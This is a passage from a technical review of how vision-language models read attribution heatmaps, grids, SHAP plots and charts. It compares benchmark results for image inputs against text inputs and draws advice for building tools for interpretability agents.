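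The gap is smaller in the larger models. GPT-4o's gap was not statistically significant. Gemini lost 15.5 points with pixel coordinates, or 11.1 excluding answers the scoring software couldn't interpret. Before blaming a model's vision for wrong locations, a tool builder should therefore ask for the same locations in a second format and check which coordinate system the model's developer used in training.

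Accuracy on colour questions also depends on the answer format. In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to choose the colour of one of four coloured squares. It was right in 84.4% of trials when the options were colour words, but in 21.8% when they were hue angles, where guessing gives 16.7%. Adding a sentence that explained which angle meant which colour raised the hue-angle score to 53.8%. In a part of *ColorBench* where models pick the numerical code of a plain colour, the best model scored only 63.5%, which may also be partly due to the format.

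Colour words can also be unreliable in prompts. Frontera Del Valle had five models name the colours of a wheel, and each produced a different set of names. Qwen3-VL-4B, for instance, called a pale red square pink. An instruction to look for "the red region" could therefore mean different things to different models, so it is better to ask for the region that matches the top of the colour bar.

Frontera Del Valle also reversed the question by giving the position and asking for the object. In this test, pixel coordinates lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on the photographs by only 3.5 points, from 96.0% to 92.5%. This suggests that software could find the hottest cell and the VLM could name what is there. However, the test may have been too easy. In the one example the paper prints, the photograph contains a microwave, and the wrong options include a kite, a baseball glove and a donut. A model could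 choose the object it sees and ignore the position.

The test with coloured squares is better evidence, because each picture contains four squares and the position matters. Using pixel coordinates in the question lowered the score from 96.7% to 76.7%. A tool can avoid this problem by drawing a ring around the hottest cell. Stronger models may not need the ring, since Gemini 3 Pro estimated temperatures about as well from coordinates as from a marked point.

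### Copying out a whole map

An agent could also try to recover all the numbers by copying the heatmap out as a grid. *Grid2Matrix* shows that models copy grids less accurately as the number of cells grows. With only three colours (white, red and blue), Gemini 3 Pro copied every 12×12 grid perfectly, and GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of them perfectly. On 20×20 grids, Gemini 3 Pro got 84.3% of the cells right and GPT-5.2 got 64.4%. At 32×32, both were close to the 33% expected from guessing. The retriever's map has 24×24 cells, and its colours are much harder to tell apart.

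The vision encoders preserved the information in the grid. For each of two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the grid directly from the encoder's output. Both probes identified every cell correctly at 32×32, while Qwen3-VL-8B itself was already close to guessing at 12×12. The probes read the encoder's output before the step that merges four patches into one token, so the information could be lost in that step or in the language model.

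In the open models, accuracy generally fell from left to right and from top to bottom, as if they were losing their place in a long answer. This suggests that much of the error occurs while the model writes. Some of the failures at 32×32 may come from cut-off or malformed answers rather than misread colours. The paper reports a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and a matrix of that size needs about that many for its digits and commas alone. GPT-5-mini got 0% of the cells right, far below guessing, which fits this explanation better than misreading. *LMM Modality Transfer* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model wrote out 5×5 grids in full but sometimes gave only the first few rows of larger ones and offered to give the rest on request.

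The probes still read at least 99.9% of the cells correctly on 20×20 grids, where many cells cross patch borders. A 24×24 map is probably coarse enough that this misalignment matters little, at least for the encoder.

On 6×6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B got 69.6% of the cells right with three colours and 82.2% with ten, even though more colours make guessing harder. The researchers suggest that a model can keep track of its position more easily when the surrounding cells vary than in a long run of one colour. If so, a smooth heatmap would be hard to read because neighbouring cells look alike. Drawing the scores in a few clearly different colour bands might help, though it would show them less precisely.

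### Grid labels and printed values

A labelled grid, with letters along one edge and numbers along the other, would let an agent report a hot cell as B3. When Frontera Del Valle wrote the nine options as A1 to C3, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.0%, which was better than with pixel coordinates but less than half its score with English names. The photographs had no grid, so the model had to work out which area each label meant. The result is a reason not to ask for grid references on an unmarked picture, but it doesn't show how well a VLM reads labels printed on the heatmap.

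English names suit only coarse divisions and would be impractical for 576 cells. When Frontera Del Valle used sixteen areas instead of nine, Qwen3-VL-4B's score with names fell to 26.0%.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* offers some evidence that printing a value in each square helps more than drawing gridlines. On 15×15 grids of black and white squares, gridlines raised Claude Opus's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%. Printing a 1 or a 0 in every square raised scores on three of the grids from 35% to about 80% for Claude, from 29% to 86% for Gemini 3, and from 39% to 51% for ChatGPT 5.2. The paper's text describes the digits as harmful to ChatGPT, but its table shows higher scores with digits on all three grids. Three grids is a very small sample, but the differences for Claude and Gemini are large.

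These results suggest that printed text works better than lines. Labelling all 576 cells of an overlay would cover the dog, so it would be more practical for software to find the few hottest regions, print a letter on each and list the letters with their coordinates and scores in text. The VLM then only has to identify what lies under each letter. This design still needs to be tested on heatmaps, including for whether the letters draw the VLM's attention away from unlabelled regions.

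### The same grid as a picture and as numbers

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, though on ARC puzzles rather than attribution maps. In an ARC puzzle, a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid of up to 30×30 cells. Zhang and colleagues gave models the grids either as lists of digits from 0 to 9 or as pictures with a different colour for each digit.

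They split each puzzle into finding the rule and applying it. To compare formats for finding the rule, they had the model apply every rule to numbers. To compare formats for applying it, they used the rules that the model had found from pictures. The table gives the share of puzzles solved. (The paper's text has slightly different figures for Gemini.)

| Model | Rule found from numbers | Rule found from pictures | Rule applied to numbers | Rule applied to pictures |
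|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Pictures helped all three models find the rule, raising scores by 3 to 3.5 points. That is 12 to 14 puzzles per model if the set had 400 puzzles, which would fit the quarter-point steps in the scores. When the models had to apply the rule, pictures lowered scores by 7 to 21 points. This loss is expected from *Grid2Matrix*, because applying a rule means writing out a complete grid. Newer models do much better on ARC, so the gap may have changed.

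The rules also differed. From pictures, models tended to describe connected blocks and patterns such as checkerboards, while from numbers they relied more on how often each digit appeared. An agent reading an attribution map needs both kinds of observation, for example that the hot region follows the dog's outline and that forty cells score above 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues got their best results by switching between formats. The model found the rule from pictures, applied it to numbers, and then checked a picture of its answer against the examples. If the check failed, it tried again in text. Checking with pictures steadily improved the results, while checking in text alone often didn't help or made the answers worse. Compared with using numbers alone, the full method raised the share of puzzles solved by up to 7.25 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.5 points with o4-mini. An interpretability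 agent could similarly form a hypothesis from the heatmap, compute the relevant totals from the array, and then look at the heatmap again for anything the totals missed.

The ARC comparison leaves out the hardest step in reading a heatmap, which is placing a shade on a scale. ARC's digits are only names for colours, so a 7 is not more than a 3. Researchers could include this step in a test using ThermEval's data. They could average each temperature array down to 24×24 cells and give a VLM either a picture of it with a colour bar or the 576 temperatures as text. In both cases, they would ask where the hottest region is, how hot it is, and whether there is a second hot region.

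## Reading values from charts and feature-importance plots

Charts show a value as the length of a bar or the height of a point, measured against an axis. This avoids the need to match a shade to a colour bar, the step at which many VLMs fail with heatmaps. The reader still has to find the right mark from its label, see where the mark ends and place that end between two printed tick values. A model that is off by one row on a chart of twenty neurons will report an accurate value for the wrong neuron.

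### SHAP values and their plots

Many feature-importance plots show SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides a prediction among the features of the input. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains, it treats each feature as a player in a cooperative game and calculates how much that player contributes to the outcome:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

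Here $N$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is a weight that makes $\varphi_i$ the average effect of adding feature $i$ across all orders of adding the features. The values sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

Suppose software divides the golden retriever's photograph into ten regions and hides some of them at a time. Ten regions have 1,024 subsets, few enough to run them all and get exact values. The baseline is 0.10, the classifier's score for "golden retriever" is 0.93, and these values make up the difference:

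| Region | SHAP value | Region | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.31 | Dog's tail | 0.07 |
| Ball | 0.29 | Fence | −0.06 |
| Dog's chest | 0.14 | Dog's legs | 0.05 |
| Dog's back | 0.11 | Sky | 0.02 |
| Lawn | −0.09 | Shadow | −0.01 |

In a plain bar chart, every bar starts at zero. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes a *waterfall plot*, which orders the bars by magnitude and starts each one where the previous one ended. Together, the bars lead from the average prediction to the one being explained. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) adds that the largest contribution is at the top, and that positive bars are red and negative ones blue. In this plot, the ball's bar would run from 0.33 to 0.62, and the reader would have to subtract to get 0.29. A *force plot* shows the same values as red and blue sections of a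 single bar.

### Which charts models read well

In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) gave six VLMs the mini-VLAT, a twelve-question test of how well people read charts. The questions cover different chart types. Some ask for a value, such as the average internet speed in Japan, or for an extreme, such as the city whose metro has the most stations. Others ask how a value changed between two dates, what the trend is, or whether one category lies inside another. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, and Dong and Crisan ran each question ten times.

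Averaging their scores over the twelve questions gives this ranking:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% |
| ChartGemma (3 billion parameters) | 58% |
| Janus-Pro (7 billion) | 41% |
| Janus-Pro (1 billion) | 33% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 20% |

ChartGemma is a small open model trained on questions about charts. The average scores don't support Dong and Crisan's description of it as performing on par with the much larger commercial models. But it did beat the other open models, two of which are more than twice its size, so training on charts helps.

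ChartGemma did well on line, bar and pie charts, which are common in news and public reports. It had more trouble with values shown as areas, the outlines of regions on maps, and stacked charts, whose pieces don't share a baseline. The bars in a waterfall plot don't share a baseline either. Dong and Crisan didn't test waterfall plots, but their results are a reason to draw attributions as plain bars that start at zero.

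The scoring rule would need to change for attribution plots. It accepted any number within 2 of the correct one, so 42 counted as correct for a true speed of 40, an error of 5%. On a chart whose longest bar is 0.31, the same rule would accept almost any answer.

### Finding the right bar and still getting it wrong

For the four open models, Dong and Crisan also mapped the parts of the chart that influenced the answer. Their method multiplies a model's attention by the gradient of the output and discards the negative gradients. It produces an attribution map, laid over the chart, for each word of the question and each layer.

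On the question about Japan, all four models connected the word "Japan" with the printed label. Only ChartGemma also gave weight to Japan's bar, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. LLaVA's answer seemed to come from general knowledge, like the 37 °C that some models reported for body parts in thermal images.

Even ChartGemma sometimes found the right mark but gave the wrong answer. In a stacked bar chart, the map highlighted the part of Seoul's bar that showed the price of peanuts, but the model gave the wrong price. In a bubble chart, the map was strongest on Shanghai, the correct answer, but the model answered Beijing. An agent's tool could therefore highlight the relevant bar and the agent could still misread its value.

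These maps are weak evidence at best, because Dong and Crisan inspected them by eye and had to choose which layer and word to look at. They argue that the maps also help detect memorized answers, which are a concern because the mini-VLAT is public and may be in the training data. But a model could attend to the correct bar and still recall the answer from training. Changing the numbers in the chart would be a better check for memorization.

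### Points on a scatter plot

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, generated new charts so that the models could not answer from memory. Their 768 scatter plots each contain 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions on axes from 0 to 8. They asked three open models to count the points, give a point's position, calculate the distance between two points, find an extreme value and calculate a mean.

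InternVL3 averaged 69.3%, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and Llama 3.2 55.0%. All three always counted a single point correctly and never counted 16 correctly. When the models had to list every point's coordinates, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the crowded ones, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

As in *Grid2Matrix*, the vision encoders had preserved what the models failed to report. Probes recovered every position from all three encoders. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main loss occurs when the information passes to the language model. Training on up to 100,000 examples raised the scores on these very simple charts to only 78% to 86%.

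They then gave the models the correct coordinates along with the plot. This helped Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision substantially on the basic questions and made little difference to InternVL3, which could already read the points. But on plots of 16 to 128 points, the coordinates made every model worse at judging correlation, assigning a point to a cluster, identifying the type of curve and finding an outlier.

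Reading an attribution bar chart with ten features is similar to answering the basic questions, so adding the values should help agents that read charts poorly and not harm those that read them well. A SHAP summary plot, however, shows a dot for every feature of every example and can contain thousands of dots. Adding all the values could make the agent worse at judging the overall pattern, so it would be more sensible to add a few statistics per feature.

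### Benchmark scores and what they leave out

Scores on benchmarks with more realistic charts have risen quickly. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses charts from research papers, people scored 80.5% and GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 47.1%. In November 2025, Google reported about 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, roughly the same as people. ChartMuseum (Tang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on questions that are hard to answer from the printed text alone, and people scored well above Gemini 2.5 Pro on it, 93% to 63%.

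All these models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Scores also depend on whether the model may run code, which lets it crop and enlarge part of a chart or measure a bar in pixels. A score obtained that way doesn't show how well the model would read the same chart in a single look.

A tool builder can measure how accurately any current model reads bar charts by generating a few hundred from random values, asking the model to report the values, and comparing its answers with the originals. The charts can have the same fonts, colours and number of bars as the ones the agent will receive. This test would measure reading error better than a general benchmark, where a single score combines reading values with arithmetic and general knowledge.

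### How large the reading error is

Polak and Morgan (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, measured the error in the values themselves. Their workflow, PlotExtract, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recover data from plots with two axes. It has four steps:

1. The model receives the plot and returns the data as numbers, or reports that it can't extract any.
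2. The model writes Python code to redraw the plot from those numbers.
3. Software runs the code and returns any error message to the model until the code works.
4. In a new conversation, the model compares the original plot with the redrawn one and answers yes or no to whether they show the same data.

They tested it on plots they had generated and on 50 plots from published papers, whose data they had extracted by hand.

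| Measure, per point | Generated plots | Published plots |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.3% | about 92% |
| Recall | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Average vertical error | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Average horizontal error | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The errors are percentages of the range of the data. A second method, which joined the points with lines and compared the lines, gave vertical errors of 5.2% and 3.4%. Both sets of errors are for plots that passed the workflow's checks, which accepted no unreadable plots but rejected 18% of the readable published ones.

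Precision and recall here mostly measure whether the number of extracted points is right, not whether each point is in the right place. To calculate them, Polak and Morgan paired extracted points with true ones, nearest pairs first, and generally continued until one list ran out. A badly misplaced point could therefore still count as found, so the average errors are the better guide to accuracy.

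Polak and Morgan found that the model tended to continue patterns, so its errors weren't entirely random. When the horizontal positions were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, it often reported the 4.1 as 4. An agent reading a plot of attribution scores by layer could similarly misread the one layer that breaks the trend, which may be the layer it was looking for.

### What survives a 5% error

The retriever's SHAP values run from −0.09 to 0.31, so an error of 5% of the range is 0.02. Suppose a model reads the ten bars from a plain chart without printed values, with an average error of that size. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, they affect some questions much more than others:

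| Question | Correct answer | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ball raise the score? | Yes, by 0.29 | Negligible |
| Which two regions contributed most? | Head and ball | Negligible, since the third bar is 0.15 shorter than the ball's |
| Did the dog's five regions together contribute more than the ball? | Yes, 0.68 against 0.29 | Negligible |
| Did the chest contribute more than the back? | Yes, by 0.03 | Wrong about 20% of the time |
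| Did the head contribute more than the ball? | Yes, by 0.02 | Wrong about 29% of the time |

With PlotExtract's vertical error of 2.6% for published plots, the model would still rank the ball above the head about 14% of the time. An error of that size would not change the signs of the large bars. The shadow's value, −0.01, is too small for the estimated length to establish its sign, but the model can read the sign from the bar's colour or its side of the zero line without measuring anything.

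Sorting the chart by magnitude removes much of the problem, because the agent then only has to read the top two labels to learn that the head ranks above the ball. Sorting doesn't help when the row order has another meaning, as in a chart of successive layers, or when the agent compares the ball's bar in charts for two classifiers.

The SHAP library's bar and waterfall plots also print a value next to each bar, so the agent can read the value instead of measuring the bar. The ten labels and values take roughly 100 tokens as text, less than half as many as a 448×448 picture, and the agent can use them to sum the dog's five regions exactly.

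An agent can also misread a plot if the plotting software renders the labels incorrectly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* concerns plots of right-to-left text made with SHAP and LIME (another attribution method, which fits a simple model around a single prediction). The labels in these plots can be misaligned or broken even when the values are correct, so an agent that gets only the image may attach correct values to the wrong words.

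### SHAP plots against SHAP tables

Systems that have language models explain SHAP results mostly give the models text. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) withholds the plot images from the model and gives it the prediction and a ranked list of the top features. *How good is my story?* (2024) also has a model write its explanation from a SHAP table. Neither paper tests whether a plot would work as well.

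*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing images with text. GPT-5.4 rated explanations of models trained on tabular data, scoring each from 1 to 7 on eight qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and GPT-5.4 rated them both as text alone and as text with a plot. The versions with a plot got higher average ratings on all eight qualities.

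This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 understood the explanations better with a plot, because it never had to answer a question about the values. There was also no version with the plot alone. A SHAP explanation is faithful if its values reflect how the model works, and plotting the same values can't make them more faithful, so the higher faithfulness ratings are a reason to doubt the ratings. GPT-5.4 may just prefer explanations that come with a figure.

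The checks on these ratings only partly support them. The average ratings from 48 people agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's (a rank correlation of 0.69), but that analysis covered only explanations without plots. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also removed features from the inputs in order of their attributed importance and measured the change in the output, a standard test of whether an attribution is right. The results were almost unrelated to GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings. An agent that chooses between explanations by how convincing they look could also misjudge which ones are faithful.

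A model can state most feature values correctly and still get the direction of a feature's influence wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured how accurately language models describe SHAP results in decisions about people, such as loan applications. Every model stated at least 90% of the features' own values correctly, such as whether an applicant had a checking account. But the two small models gave the wrong direction of influence for roughly a quarter of the features. In 86% of the direction errors across all models, the model presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection.

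Three facts accounted for 43% of the sign errors on a dataset of German loan applications: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". All three sound unfavourable, but according to the SHAP values they helped the applicant. GPT-4o-mini also ranked checking-account status first regardless of its actual rank. These models apparently relied on prior associations over the results shown, so a clearer bar chart or table might not prevent the errors.

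Checking the text against the numbers is a more direct remedy. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one model writes the explanation and another extracts each feature's stated rank, sign and value. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. This check is possible only because the system kept the table. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, 82% of the rank errors had the correct top three features in the wrong order, and such a comparison would catch these easily.

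A proper test of plots against tables would show the model the same SHAP values as a plot, as a table and as both. The model would then give the sign of a feature's value, the top three features in order, the difference between two features and the total for a group of features. Half the examples should contradict common expectations, because otherwise a model could score well by ignoring the SHAP values and guessing. No study described here has run this test.

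### Turning the chart back into a table

Researchers had already tried to get the advantages of text by converting chart images into tables. DePlot (Liu et al., 2022) is a model trained to convert a chart into its underlying table. A separate language model then answers questions from the table without receiving the image. This division made sense because language models were already good at reasoning about numbers, while VLMs of the time were poor at reading charts. PlotExtract does the same conversion using a general VLM with no special training.

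Extracting values from a chart makes sense when the underlying data is unavailable. For example, an agent reviewing earlier research may need values from a published figure, or a colleague may have saved only a screenshot of a dashboard. PlotExtract's last two steps are particularly useful in these cases because redrawing the chart can expose a missed curve or a misread axis.

An agent running its own experiments shouldn't need to read values from a chart, because the attribution tool has the SHAP values in memory before it draws anything. If the tool returns only the chart, the agent has to estimate numbers that the software already had. A tool that draws a chart should therefore also return the values, or save them in a file that the agent's code can open.

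## IsoBench and the advantage of text for exact problems

When a tool returns both a chart and its values, the model may answer better from one than from the other. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares images with text on 1,887 problems that have exact answers, across ten tasks in mathematics, graph algorithms, chess, physics and chemistry. Each problem comes as one image and one or more texts. The forms are *isomorphic*, meaning one could in principle reconstruct each from the other, so a difference in score should come from the form, not from missing information.

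### One network, drawn and written

In the maximum-flow task, pipes of limited capacity connect a few points, and the model has to work out how much can flow from a source to a sink. One problem gives the model an *adjacency matrix*, the grid of numbers inside this table:

| Pipe | to point 0 | to point 1 | to point 2 | to point 3 | to point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from point 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
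| from point 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| from point 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| from point 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| from point 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is the capacity of one pipe, and a 0 means no pipe. Point 0 is the source and point 4 is the sink. The first row shows that at most 7 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 16 can leave the source. Points 1, 2 and 3 can pass everything they receive from the source on to the sink, because the last column gives them capacities of 7, 4 and 6. So the answer is 16.

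The image shows the same network as circles and arrows, with the capacities in green. The model has to match each capacity to its arrow and see which way the arrow points before it can calculate anything. A third form tells the problem as a story. In a related task, which asks whether two points in a graph are connected, the story is about driving from one city to another.

### Results in 2024

All three commercial VLMs scored higher on average with text than with images, by 14.9 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 28.7 for Claude 3 Opus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks. "Position" refers to FEN, a compact notation for where the chess pieces stand.

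| Task | Text form | GPT-4 Turbo, image | GPT-4 Turbo, text | Claude 3 Opus, image | Claude 3 Opus, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a function's breakpoints | formula | 5.9 | 86.7 | 31.7 | 98.4 |
| Even, odd or neither | formula | 56.3 | 77.1 | 43.2 | 73.7 |
| Convex or concave | formula | 74.8 | 65.6 | 49.6 | 91.4 |
| Are two points connected? | story | 75.8 | 95.1 | 53.1 | 94.5 |
| Maximum flow | matrix | 36.7 | 32.8 | 12.5 | 56.3 |
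| Maximum flow | story | 36.7 | 56.3 | 12.5 | 73.4 |
| Who won the chess game? | list of moves | 54.3 | 85.7 | 41.5 | 66.3 |
| Who won the chess game? | position | 54.3 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 74.4 |

A formula and a plot can hold the same information but require very different amounts of work. A breakpoint is a place where a line made of straight pieces changes slope. The formula puts each piece on its own row, so the model can find the number of breakpoints by counting the rows and subtracting one. With the plot, it has to find each bend visually. In one of the even-or-odd problems, a single term in the formula, −3x⁵, breaks the symmetry. In the plot, that term makes the two top corners differ slightly, and GPT-4 Turbo missed the difference and called the function even.

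The chess results are weaker evidence for text than they appear, because the text contained more information than the image. Across both chess tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.8% with text and 27.6% with images, but the text for that score was the list of moves, which records the whole game, while the image showed only the final position. When the text also gave only the position, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the image, and Gemini did much better with it (45.7% against 8.1%). One of the two tasks, finding the best move in a puzzle, adds almost no evidence because no model solved more than 4.5% of the puzzles.

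The average gaps also favour text because Fu and colleagues used the text form that worked best for each model. On maximum flow problems, replacing the matrix with a story raised Claude 3 Opus's score by 17 points. GPT-4 Turbo did better with the drawing than with the matrix, but by only five problems out of 128. A tool builder who chooses text therefore still has to choose which form of text, and that choice can matter as much as the one between text and image.

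### Results in 2026

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten newer models on two IsoBench tasks. For the even-or-odd task, they used the LaTeX formula instead of the Python code. They warn that code and prose are not interchangeable, so if models do better with code than with images, the reason could be that they do better with code than with prose. For maximum flow, they used the matrix and named the source and sink in the prompt, because the drawing marks them by colour, which can't be shown in the matrix.

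Text did better than images in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by a median of 13.7 points on even-or-odd and 31.6 on maximum flow. The table shows five of the models. The even-or-odd scores are F1 averaged over the three possible answers, and the maximum-flow scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Even or odd: text | Image | Both | Maximum flow: text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
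| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 73.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 98.4 | 84.3 | 98.4 | 81.3 | 39.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.4 | 85.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 71.9 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.4 | 87.6 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.4 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 59.4 |

The gap has narrowed but not closed. On maximum flow with the matrix, it fell from 44 points for Claude 3 Opus to 24 for Claude Sonnet 5. On even-or-odd, it fell from about 30 points to 13.

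These results may exaggerate the gap for a current agent. Javadov and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6-Terra is its developer's strongest model. The gap can also depend heavily on the prompt. When a second prompt asked GPT-5.6-Terra to report on its use of the input along with its answer, its image score on maximum flow rose from 39.1% to 62.5% and its text score fell to 69.5%, narrowing the gap from 42 points to 7. Claude Sonnet 5's gap hardly changed.

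An agent that gets a result only as an image or only as text probably can't tell when it needs the other form. Javadov and colleagues gave each model one form and asked what it would answer if it also had the other. On maximum-flow problems, the models expected to change their answers at a median rate of 0%, but the median rate was 34.4% when they received both forms. Expecting no change is reasonable if both forms contain the same information and the model has read the first one correctly. If a tool sends only a picture unless the agent asks for the numbers, the agent may therefore not ask when it needs them.

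### Chess, chemistry, music and graphs

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, took their problems from fields in which people already use both a written notation and a picture. They paired chess positions in FEN with pictures of the board, strings for molecules with structural diagrams, ABC notation for tunes with sheet music, and adjacency matrices with drawn graphs. The benchmark has 3,200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. They tested 21 models. These are the percentages for two of the strongest:

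| Domain | GPT-5: text | Image | Both | Claude Opus 4.1: text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 93.6 |

The advantage of text depends heavily on the notation. Text has a large advantage for music and usually for graphs. In chess, its advantage is small for Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 does better with images. FEN, the chess notation, writes the board as a short string whose columns don't line up, so a model has to reconstruct the board before it can work out which pieces attack which. The matrix used for graphs keeps its rows and separates its entries with commas.

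Overall, Claude Opus 4.1 chose the same option from the text as from the image on only 57.5% of questions, and GPT-5 on 62.7%. An agent that sees the same result as text and as an image, in separate conversations, could treat differing answers as a sign that it has misread the text or the image.

### Giving the model both forms

The evidence for sending both an image and text is mixed. Fu and colleagues put every form of a problem into one prompt. On maximum flow, this beat the best single text form for all three models, and GPT-4 Turbo rose from 56.3% to 65.6%. On connectivity, it did worse than the story alone for all three, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from 95.1% to 83.6%. The image may not have caused the drop, because the prompt also included the matrix.

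*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) ran IsoBench on four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models averaged 58.7% with images, 66.2% with text and 63.6% with both. Adding the image to the text lowered three models' scores and raised the fourth's by 0.4 points. In the 2026 results on maximum flow, adding the image lowered the scores of eight of the ten models, mostly by a few points, though GPT-5.6-Terra lost 19 points.

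The exceptions are large. Qwen3.5 9B read the matrices badly and went from 26.6% to 59.4% when it also had the drawings. GPT-5's score on graphs in SEAM rose from 79.1% to 99.9% with both forms. If its errors with text and with images were independent, always choosing the better of its two answers would score only about 93%. GPT-5 must therefore fail on different problems with text than with images, or having both must clear up some misunderstanding of the task. Claude Opus 4.1, which already scored 97.4% from the text, lost almost four points when given both. A picture seems most likely to help a model that has trouble with the text, and a tool builder can check for that trouble by testing the model on text alone.

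Wang and colleagues also built artificial problems to find out when a second form helps. The model receives facts such as "Bob is curious" and rules such as "Curious people are purple", and has to choose the conclusion that follows. The rules are always text, but a fact can be text, a simple diagram or speech. The table shows average accuracy when text, diagram and speech each carry a fact, next to accuracy when all the facts are text.

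| What the three forms contain | All three forms | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| Different facts, each enough for the answer | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Different facts, all of them necessary | 52.0% | 94.6% |

The last row matters most for an agent studying the golden retriever. The photograph shows where the dog and the ball are, the grid of numbers gives the scores, and the agent needs both to answer. The four models did worst on problems that spread necessary facts across forms. They are small and a year old, and speech was one of the forms, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. A simple remedy substantially raised accuracy on related problems, in which one form held the decisive fact and the others held distractions. The models listed the facts in every form before reasoning about them.

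Fu and colleagues had tried a similar remedy for problems that come only as an image, having the model describe the image and then answer from the description alone. On maximum flow, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 36.7% to 52.3%, close to its score with the original text, but raised Claude 3 Opus's only from 12.5% to 22.7%. The descriptions sometimes left out essential information. For a question about which magnets attract each other more strongly, for example, they gave the distance between the magnets but not their sizes.

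### Why text does better

One explanation is that VLMs have had more practice with text. A VLM usually starts from a language model that has already learned to reason over huge amounts of text, and it sees far fewer pictures of graphs or functions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which compares the same text as characters and as pixels, supports this explanation. On synthetic images of questions from two knowledge tests, most models scored 1 to 8 points lower than with characters, and on school mathematics several lost more than 60 points. On pages from real research papers, which models have presumably seen often in training, almost all of them did better with the image. Attribution plots are much rarer, but Shrivastava and colleagues improved results by fine-tuning on thermal images, which suggests that practice would help with attribution plots too.

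Another possible explanation is that the vision encoder loses detail. Tang and colleagues found severe errors on graph drawings where the border between two patches ran close to a crossing of two lines. But changing the image resolution changed scores by at most 1.6 points, which makes a general lack of detail unlikely. The probes in *Grid2Matrix* and in Tartaglini and colleagues' work also recovered information from the encoder that the models failed to report, at least for simple grids and scatter plots.

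The problem may instead be how the language model uses the image. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares the parts of a VLM that handle the same task in each form, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a text, and finds that they barely overlap. The image tokens come to resemble the model's representations of text only in its deeper layers, which leaves few layers to reason about them. When the researchers fed those deeper representations into earlier layers, performance on the images improved.

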